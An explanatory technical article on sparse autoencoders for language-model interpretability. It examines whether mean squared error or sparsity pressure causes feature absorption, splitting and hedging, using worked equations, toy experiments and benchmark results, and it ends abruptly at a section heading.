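# Mean squared error in sparse autoencoder training: which failures it causes and what can replace it

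## What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do and how it fails

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long vector of numbers and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. An SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers hope each direction stands for one concept a person can name. Most SAEs learn by minimising the mean squared error (MSE) between activations and their reconstructions, under some limit on how many directions are in use at once. Many of the learned directions match recognisable concepts, but others have faults that recur across models and training methods. Squared error is an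 obvious possible cause of these faults.

### Why activations need decomposing

In language models, a single neuron, which is one number in the vector, rarely represents a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we can infer very little about the input from knowing that this neuron is active.

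The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions. A feature is a concept that the network itself represents, assumed to take the form of a direction in the space of activations. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. These directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, but this causes little error if the neighbours are seldom active. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ perpendicular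 directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

If this picture is right, an activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set that nobody knows in advance. Recovering them means learning more directions than the space has dimensions. The same vector can then be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and only the assumption that few features are active at once narrows the choice. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

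### The equations

Write $x$ for an activation. An SAE has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $M$ numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the $M$ hidden units is called a latent, and $M$ is the width of the SAE. A latent's encoder direction is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when and how strongly the latent fires. When it fires, the latent adds its decoder direction to the reconstruction. This direction is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and usually has unit norm. The encoder and decoder directions can differ, and some failures consist of this mismatch. The $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The simplest choice of $\sigma$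 is ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" for what an SAE has learned and "feature" for what the language model is supposed to contain. The distinction matters because every failure described below is a mismatch between latents and features.

In its original form the training loss, averaged over many activations, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

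The first term of the loss, the squared error, is the squared Euclidean distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a hard limit. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each input and zeroes the rest, and the main loss is then squared error alone:

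$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing. A fixed $k$ gives a simple input as many latents as a complicated one. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) therefore applies the limit to a whole batch. The encoder keeps the $Bk$ largest entries across $B$ inputs, so one input may use more than $k$ latents and another fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, because otherwise the result for one input would depend on the other inputs in its batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

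TopK moves the pressure to use few latents out of the loss and into the encoder, so squared error is still not the only influence on training. The term "sparsity pressure" refers to this pressure in either place.

Squared error is still used despite these changes. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 to a million latents for Google's Gemma 3 models, using squared error plus a penalty on the number of active latents. They then fine-tuned a few of them on a loss that also depends on the model's output.

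### A worked reconstruction

Take an activation of three numbers, $x = (3, 2, 1)$, and an SAE with four latents and no offsets. Let the decoder directions be

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 0.8, 0.6), \quad d_3 = (0, -0.6, 0.8), \quad d_4 = (-0.6, 0, 0.8)$$

and let each encoder direction equal its decoder direction. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives $3$, $2.2$, $-0.4$ and $-1$. ReLU zeroes the last two, so two latents are active. The decoder adds up their contributions:

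$$\hat{x} = 3\,d_1 + 2.2\,d_2 = (3,\ 1.76,\ 1.32)$$

The error is $x - \hat{x} = (0,\ 0.24,\ -0.32)$, and the squared error is $0.24^2 + 0.32^2 = 0.16$. Under TopK with $k = 2$, this is the whole loss. With $k = 1$, TopK would keep only the first latent, and the squared error would rise to $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$.

Under the L1 form with $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds $0.1 \times (3 + 2.2) = 0.52$, for a total of $0.68$. Lowering the first latent from $3$ to $2.95$ reduces this total, because it raises the squared error by $0.0025$ but cuts the penalty by $0.005$. Training therefore pushes the latent below a value that the encoder had exactly right. The sparsity term causes this shrinkage, which distorts the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues count it among their reasons for dropping the L1 penalty.

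The leftover error in the example has length $0.4$ and adds $0.16$ to the squared error whichever way it points, even if the model's later layers depend heavily on one direction and not at all on another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that squared error therefore weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, which can differ from how much that direction affects the model's behaviour.

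Squared error is used partly for convenience, but Bricken and colleagues also chose it to protect against latents that mix concepts. They had first tried to train language models whose neurons each stood for one concept, and they concluded that the models' own training loss works against this. That loss is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four concepts, A to D, never occur together and each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three for the rest, at an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Under squared error, they noted, mixed and pure representations can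 score the same, and in some conditions the pure one scores better. Hedging, the last of the failures below, is a case where this protection fails.

### Three ways an SAE goes wrong

**Feature absorption** occurs when a general latent does not fire on some inputs because a more specific latent fires there and includes the general latent's direction in its own. It affects parent and child features, where the child is present only when the parent is. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but does not fire on New York or Detroit. Latents for those cities fire instead, and their decoder directions contain the "US city" direction as well as what is specific to each city.

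Absorption makes a latent unreliable as a detector. Someone who looks through the inputs on which the US-cities latent fires most strongly will see only US cities and label it accordingly, because those examples don't show the cities it misses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a latent for words starting with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Gaps like these matter little for a spelling feature, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the problem and found it in every language-model SAE it tested, is concerned with bias and deception. A monitor for either one that has unexplained gaps could be worse than none, because people would trust it. Absorption also makes it harder to trace a computation through a handful of latents, because the general concept may be acting through dozens of specific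 ones.

Bricken and colleagues found a similar gap before the problem had a name. A latent for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

**Feature splitting** occurs when a wider SAE divides one feature among several more specific latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving no general punctuation latent. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

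When a latent splits, a user who wants the general concept must find and combine all the pieces, and may not know how many there are. This is often only a nuisance. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They point out that both are easy to identify and that some purposes require the finer distinction. Splitting becomes a real error when the language model uses the general concept but the SAE has latents only for fragments of it. In a clean split, unlike in absorption, the latents together still cover every case of the concept.

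**Feature hedging** occurs when a latent mixes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Suppose a narrow SAE has a latent for dogs but none for leashes. Leashes appear mostly in text about dogs, so a "dog" direction that includes a little of "leash" gives a smaller squared error on average than a pure "dog" direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found a similar case in a real SAE. One latent responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. When they added another latent to the SAE, the new latent came to represent style sheets, and the "rel" latent lost part of its style-sheet component.

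Hedging mixes a little of other, correlated features into the SAE's latents. The dog latent responds weakly to a leash even when there is no dog, which makes detection less accurate. Adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to steer the text towards dogs also steers it towards leashes. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso expect hedging to be normal in SAEs trained on language models, because almost every feature is correlated with another and even very wide SAEs seem to miss features. They suspect, but have not shown, that hedging helps explain why SAEs do worse than simple supervised methods at detection and steering.

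### How researchers measure an SAE

A handful of measures recur in the literature on SAE objectives.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| L0 | The average number of latents active per input (2 in the worked example) |
| Fraction of variance explained | One minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean activation |
| Rise in cross-entropy loss | How much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
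| KL divergence | How far the model's output probabilities move under the same replacement: $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, with $p$ the original probabilities and $q$ the new ones |
| Sparse probing | How well a simple classifier recognises a labelled concept from one latent or a few |
| SAEBench | A public suite of eight tests, among them sparse probing and absorption |

The first two take little compute and have guided most work on SAE design, but we cannot tell from them whether the latents match features. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a direction for each one, but we would learn nothing from it. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that gains on the usual measures do not reliably lead to better results on the practical tests.

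Measures of the model's output can also mislead. Many papers report the rise in cross-entropy as "loss recovered", on a scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it intact. Zeroing does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scores 98.2%, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

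### What it would mean for squared error to be at fault

Three parts of an SAE's objective could produce a failure: the distance that scores reconstruction errors, the sparsity pressure, and the limited width. If MSE causes absorption, an SAE trained with another distance, at the same width and under the same sparsity pressure, should not show absorption. If the sparsity pressure causes a failure, the failure should persist under another distance but change with how many latents may fire or how the objective penalizes active latents. If the limited width causes it, the failure should change with the total number of latents.

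Different parts of the training loss can cause different failures. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trace absorption to the sparsity pressure and hedging to squared error, and they report that absorption gets worse as an SAE widens while hedging gets worse as it narrows. If they are right, no width avoids both, and a better distance measure could fix hedging without affecting absorption. A failure can also have more than one cause. The dog latent shifts towards "leash" because doing so lowers the squared error, but only while "leash" has no latent of its own.

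Some alternatives to mean squared error still compare activations but change how much each kind of error counts, while others compare the model's outputs, for instance by KL divergence. Either kind can seem to help for an unrelated reason. Changing the reconstruction term also shifts its balance against an L1 penalty, so the new SAE may have more active latents than the old one. A fair comparison has to match the number of active latents (L0) as well as width.

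## Feature absorption: which part of the objective causes it

Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the sparsity pressure, and most of the evidence supports this. An SAE that absorbs a general feature into a specific latent can still reconstruct every activation exactly, with fewer active latents. The reconstruction term then does not penalize absorption. It is less obvious that sparsity pressure is the cause in TopK SAEs, where squared error is the whole loss.

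### The latent that misses "short"

The clearest case comes from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. Chanin and colleagues examined one trained on layer 3 of the 2-billion-parameter model. It has about 16,000 latents, with an average of 59 active per token. Latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are on S tokens with the share of S tokens it activates on, and a perfect score is 1. But the latent does not activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, activates instead.

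The language model can spell "short", and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can detect the first letter from the model's activation for that word. The probe's weights give a direction for "starts with S". The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

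Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and set the latents on that token to zero one at a time. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that only the missing latent could change the output. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. The latent for "short" therefore carries the information that the word starts with S, and the model uses that information.

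### Counting absorption with first letters

Spelling makes a good test because anyone can check the right answer for every token. Chanin and colleagues measure absorption in four steps:

1. Train a probe for each letter on the model's activations.
2. Find the SAE's own latents for the letter. Start with the best single latent, and add another whenever it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as the one between "l" and "L".
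3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
4. Zero the active latents on those tokens. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens with that first letter that the probe identifies. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they judge that any lead between 0.5 and 3 would work as well.

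They applied the measure to all the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents in layers 0 to 17. They also trained their own SAEs on two other small models, using L1 for Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK for Llama 3.2 1B. All of these SAEs showed absorption. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, the rate was higher in those with a lower L0 or more latents.

These rates are probably too low. The measure ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction, and cases where the general latent fires weakly instead of not at all. It also stops working after layer 17. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original token has little effect.

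SAEBench uses a variant without this limit. The variant replaces the zeroing step with a direct measurement of each latent's contribution along the probe direction (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, 2025). *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies two scores of this kind. Full absorption requires the letter's own latents to be inactive while one other latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. Mean fractional absorption also counts cases where the letter's latents fire but supply too little, and it lets up to three other latents make up the difference. Absorption rates from different versions of the metric are not comparable.

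The link between low L0 and absorption is consistent with sparsity causing absorption but does not establish it, because SAEs with a lower L0 also have a larger squared error. Separating the effects of sparsity and squared error requires a case where the true features are known.

### A toy model with known features

Chanin and colleagues built such a case from four features, each a unit vector in 50 dimensions and perpendicular to the others. Each training input was the sum of its active features. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on squared error plus an L1 penalty.

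When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four exactly. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 appear only when feature 0 did, still on 5% of inputs, and changed nothing else. After that, the latent for feature 0 fired only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 added the directions of both features. Features 2 and 3, which remained independent, still had perfect latents.

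Limited width cannot explain this result, since the SAE had a latent for every feature. The result also appeared under weak sparsity pressure, with an L1 coefficient of 0.00003.

### Why the penalty favours absorption

The appendix to the same paper contains a proof that covers every degree of absorption, from $\delta = 0$ (none) to $\delta = 1$ (complete). Let $f_p$ and $f_c$ be the parent and child features, again perpendicular unit vectors. The published proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as it absorbs more. Most SAEs fix decoder directions at unit length, and with that constraint the encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$ are

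$$e_p = f_p - \delta f_c, \qquad e_c = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\, f_c, \qquad d_p = f_p, \qquad d_c = \frac{f_c + \delta f_p}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

When the parent appears alone, the parent latent fires at 1, the child latent is silent, and the reconstruction is exact. When both features appear, the parent latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the child latent at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The reconstruction is then

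$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta) f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c$$

This is exact too. The child never appears alone, so the squared error is zero for every value of $\delta$.

The penalty does depend on $\delta$. If the parent appears alone with probability $q$ and with the child with probability $r$, the expected L1 norm is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_1 = q + r\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

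Its slope, $r\big(\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2} - 1\big)$, is negative for every $\delta$, so more absorption always means a lower penalty. With the parent alone on 20% of inputs and both features on 5%, as in the toy model, the values are:

| Degree of absorption $\delta$ | Squared error | Expected L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

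The L1 norm falls steadily as absorption increases, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. L0 drops only at complete absorption, when the parent latent stops firing on the joint inputs. Since the error is zero in every row, complete absorption has the lowest loss of these solutions for any positive $\lambda$, which explains how such a small coefficient could produce it.

The proof assumes that the parent always has the same strength. When Chanin and colleagues let that strength vary around 1, absorption became partial. On an input with both features at strength 1, the child latent fired at 1.27 and the parent latent at 0.22, which matches the formulas above with $\delta \approx 0.78$. The parent latent fired at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and was silent when it was 0.75. These results also fit the formulas, in which the parent latent fires only by the amount that the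 parent's strength exceeds $\delta$.

Squared error limits absorption in this version. The child latent adds a fixed amount of the parent feature's direction, and the parent latent can add more but cannot subtract any. With complete absorption, the reconstruction would therefore contain too much of that direction whenever the parent feature was weak.

Partial absorption also occurs if the child feature sometimes appears without its parent. When the child appears alone, its latent wrongly adds a small amount $\delta$ of the parent direction, which gives a squared error of $\delta^2$. For small $\delta$, this error is less than the reduction in the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to $\delta$, so a little absorption still lowers the total loss. Chanin and colleagues let the child appear alone 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.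 In a related run, members of the group raised the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 without changing the reconstruction term, and the parent latent's activation on such inputs fell from 0.61 to zero.

### When squared error is the whole loss

A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so if it absorbs features, squared error must be the cause. To see how, we can compare two SAEs on the same two features. Each SAE has two latents and $k = 1$, so only one latent can fire per input.

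The faithful SAE has decoder directions $f_p$ and $f_c$. It exactly reconstructs inputs that contain only the parent, but on joint inputs it must drop one of the two features, for a squared error of 1. Joint inputs make up 5% of the data, so the expected error is 0.05. The absorbing SAE has decoder directions $f_p$ and $(f_p + f_c)/\sqrt{2}$. Its first latent reconstructs the parent alone and its second reconstructs the pair, so its error is zero.

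So squared error favors absorption here, but only because the number of active latents is limited. With $k = 2$ both SAEs have zero error, so the loss favors neither. In a full-sized SAE other features compete for the same $k$ places, so absorption reduces the error by freeing a place for another feature. The same happens with BatchTopK. Over 100 inputs the faithful SAE needs 30 active latents and the absorbing one needs 25. If the limit is 25, the faithful SAE has to drop five, and its average error is again 0.05.

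Another distance would not reverse this ranking. Let $D(x, \hat{x})$ be any measure of error that is zero when the reconstruction is exact and positive otherwise. The absorbing SAE scores zero on every input. The faithful SAE scores at least

$$0.05 \times \min\big\{ D(f_p + f_c,\, f_p),\; D(f_p + f_c,\, f_c) \big\} > 0$$

This holds for the unsquared distance, the sum of absolute errors, and a squared error that weights directions unequally, as long as every weight is positive. If an L1 penalty replaces the limit, both SAEs have $D = 0$, so the penalty determines which has the lower loss.

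KL divergence between the model's outputs can be zero even for an inexact reconstruction, if the later layers don't use the missing part. It might then be equal for the two SAEs. It cannot be lower for the faithful one, because an exact reconstruction leaves the output unchanged and already gives the lowest possible value.

This argument is limited because SAEs trained on language models never reconstruct activations exactly, so absorption usually adds some error, as it did when the parent's strength varied. Replacing MSE with a different distance could change how much error absorption adds, and therefore how much absorption occurs, but it wouldn't inherently reduce absorption.

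Chanin and colleagues confirmed that absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$ on 12 perpendicular features. The parent feature was active on 40% of inputs, and the child was active on 60% of those. Each of the other ten was independently active on 15% of inputs. As before, the parent's encoder had a gap, and the child's decoder contained the parent's direction.

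Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a lemma (Lemma 4.1 in their paper) that covers both kinds of sparsity pressure and allows features of any strength. Suppose the parent has strength $a$ on some input and the child's own part has strength $b$. Absorption to degree $\alpha$ changes the two activations from $a$ and $b$ to

$$(1-\alpha)\,a \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{(\alpha a)^2 + b^2}$$

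The second expression is the hypotenuse of a right triangle with sides $\alpha a$ and $b$, so it is less than $\alpha a + b$. The sum of the activations is therefore below $a + b$ for any $\alpha > 0$, and an L1 penalty favours absorption. With $a = b = 1$, the total matches the formula in the previous section. For TopK, the lemma compares the two extremes. The input needs two latents at $\alpha = 0$ and one at $\alpha = 1$, so absorption frees a place for another feature.

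The lemma assumes equally good reconstruction throughout. This is a strong assumption because a latent has a single decoder direction, so it can represent the right mixture on every input only if the ratio of $a$ to $b$ stays constant. Where the ratio varies, absorption increases the error, and we should expect partial absorption. Jin and colleagues apply the same algebra to splitting and use the lemma to motivate a penalty computed across a whole batch.

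### Two accounts that give squared error a larger part

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) attribute feature absorption to the reconstruction objective in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They prove that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, many sets of weights reach zero error under a simplified loss, and some of these contain none of the true features. They also prove that training can stall at points where some latents respond to several features and changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss.

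Hierarchies of concepts produce firing patterns like this. In one example with four dog breeds, one latent fires on Border Collies and another fires on the other three breeds, though ideally there would be a single latent for dogs.

This shows that squared error does too little to identify features, which agrees with the zeros in the table above. It does not explain as well why absorption is so common. The simplified loss treats features as if they appeared one at a time, so it leaves out the inputs where features occur together and absorption saves a latent. The stalling points also have positive error, and a better optimiser might escape them. But in the toy model, absorption has a lower loss than the faithful solution, so better optimisation would not remove it.

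Squared error enters more directly in a threshold that Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive, but they use "absorption" for something else. In their model a general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active together, and each child's direction is the parent's unit vector plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Representing every child with its own latent gives zero error and costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty. A single parent latent costs only $\lambda$, but it loses the children's own parts, at a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent latent is cheaper when

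$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. The choice of distance matters in this comparison because the two solutions have different errors, unlike in the proof by Chanin and colleagues.

When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data, the crossover fell within one step of the predicted $k$ in 12 of 16 settings. Their first test on a real language model, Pythia-160m, failed because the correlation was +0.41 and they had committed in advance to −0.6 or lower. After that failure, they developed a second measure and applied it unchanged to new families of concepts, where the correlation was −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another.

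They state their theorem does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured, and they link those gaps to the L1 penalty. But the BatchTopK experiment produced the gaps without L1, which is evidence against that link.

### Changing the sparsity mechanism

Another way to test the sparsity explanation is to keep squared error and change how an SAE limits its active latents. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Its SAE contains a small extra network that takes each activation as input and sets how many latents may be used for it. A penalty keeps the average near a target $k$. The selection is gradual for most of training, so that the extra network can learn by gradient descent, and becomes a hard TopK at the end.

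They trained this design and the standard ones on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents each, and scored them with SAEBench. The absorption scores, where lower is better, were:

| Target $k$ | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 |

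The number of active latents affects absorption more than the rule for choosing them. TopK's absorption score falls by about four fifths between $k = 20$ and $k = 320$. The differences between methods at a given $k$ are smaller. SoftSAE absorbs more than TopK at $k = 20$ but less from $k = 40$ upwards, so an adaptive budget seems to reduce absorption only when the budget is not too small.

At $k = 80$, SoftSAE had 74 latents active on average, so its advantage there does not come from using more latents. It reconstructed slightly worse than TopK, explaining 87.4% of the variance against 88.2%. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own, scored lower than all three designs up to $k = 160$. Stępień and colleagues give one figure per setting without error bars, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

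Chanin and colleagues found that first-letter latents in SAEs with a high L0 miss few true cases but raise many false alarms, while those in SAEs with a low L0 do the opposite. Letting more latents fire reduces missed cases partly by making latents less selective, so a low absorption score at high $k$ does not make a latent a good detector.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption in the L1 case also depends on the parent latent having different encoder and decoder directions. To stay inactive when the child is present, the parent latent needs the encoder direction $f_p - \delta f_c$, but its decoder direction remains $f_p$. An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction for both, so it cannot absorb features this way.

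*Broken Latents*, a forum post by members of the group that named absorption, reports that a tied SAE recovers all the features in the four-feature toy model. The post also tests SAEs with eight latents on four independent features, each active on 20% of inputs. The ordinary SAE used a spare latent for a pair of features that co-occurred by chance, and only this latent fired when both were active. The tied SAE learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. Merging therefore needs only a spare latent and a penalty that favors it, even when the features are not parent and child.

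Tying removes the mismatch, but a hard limit on the number of active latents can produce absorption without one. Suppose that in the $k = 1$ example the encoder and decoder share the directions $f_p$ and $(f_p + f_c)/\sqrt{2}$. When the parent appears alone, the latents give 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the first. When the parent and child appear together, they give 1 and 1.41, so TopK keeps the second. Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent latent is again inactive on the pair, this time because of the selection step rather than the untied encoder that caused the gap under L1.

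*Broken Latents* also trained tied SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU, an activation function that zeroes any value below a learned threshold, and still found what looked like absorption. The paper attributes this to a real SAE having fewer latents than the model has features. In a toy version with 20 features and five latents, tied latents for two children each took in part of a parent that had no latent of its own. This resembles hedging more than absorption. The paper's suggestion to try a loss other than squared error also concerns latents that mix features in very narrow SAEs, where no parent latent goes silent.

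Other interpretability researchers objected to tied weights when the toy results first appeared online. One objection was that tied SAEs need many more active latents on real activations, while the latents that untied SAEs find are mostly interpretable and useful. Another was that the decoder should match the feature's direction, but the encoder has to distinguish the feature from similar ones, and the best direction for that may be tilted away from theirs. Toy models with a few tidy features hardly need separate encoder and decoder directions, so they make tying look better than it is.

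The reply was that sparsity gained through absorption is not worth having. Some of the model's features, such as one for nouns, may be active very often, and an SAE that represented them faithfully would have a higher L0.

Measurements of released SAEs do not settle the dispute. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. The average drops to about 0.55 in the early layers, and it is lower again for a set of SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Complete absorption in the two-feature example gives 0.71 for both latents, so absorption could explain gaps of this size. But an encoder that tilts away from similar features to avoid false alarms would also produce them.

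Some researchers tie the weights anyway. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does so partly to prevent absorption, and accepts that reconstruction may suffer.

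## Feature hedging: where squared error is the cause

Absorption requires one latent for the parent and another for the child. When the SAE has room for only one latent, the same two features produce hedging instead. A single latent cannot reconstruct both the parent alone and the parent with its child, so some error is unavoidable. The distance measure determines which latent direction minimizes the total error.

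### Experiments with one latent

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with a single latent on data containing two features. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions, and each had strength 1 when active. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs. The experiments differed in how often feature 2 was active with and without feature 1.

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
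|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only | Not needed |
| Parent and child | 20% | 0% | Feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | No |

In the independent case the latent was clean, but the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ had learned feature 2 at strength 0.2, the probability that feature 2 is active. The offset acts like a latent that is always on, so every feature in the data is in effect its child.

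The L1 penalty helps only when mixing makes the latent fire more. With positively correlated features, a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires when feature 2 appears alone, which increases the penalty. An L1 coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing, while 0.001 did not. The penalty doesn't help when a child feature is mixed into its parent's latent, because the child never appears without the parent and so causes no extra firing. It also doesn't help with a negative component, which can only make the latent fire less.

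In these experiments, hedging also depended on the SAE being too narrow. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both the correlated and the anti-correlated features exactly, even with the coefficient at 0.001.

### Why squared error produces a mixture

The point with the lowest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean. Take the offset in the independent experiment. If it contains feature 2 at strength $\beta$, the average squared error along feature 2 is

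$$0.2\,(1-\beta)^2 + 0.8\,\beta^2$$

The mean squared error is lowest at $\beta = 0.2$, where it is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at $\beta = 0$. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so an error of 0.2 on most inputs adds less to the mean than an error of 1 on a few.

The same reasoning applies to the latent. Suppose it fires at strength 1 whenever feature 1 is present. Let $p_1$ be the probability of feature 2 when feature 1 is present, and $p_0$ the probability when it is absent. The SAE can output only two vectors, one with the latent on and one with it off, and the best choice for each is the mean activation in that state. This gives

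$$b_{\text{dec}} = p_0 f_2, \qquad d = f_1 + (p_1 - p_0)\,f_2$$

For the four rows of the table, the formula gives the latent's share of feature 2 as 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, with the right sign each time. The trained latent in the parent-and-child case held slightly more than 0.2, because a latent that contains some of feature 2 also fires more strongly when feature 2 is present. The formula also explains why hedging in a latent depends on correlation. If feature 2 is equally common in both states, the offset absorbs all of it, leaving none in the latent.

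### A parent and child worked by hand

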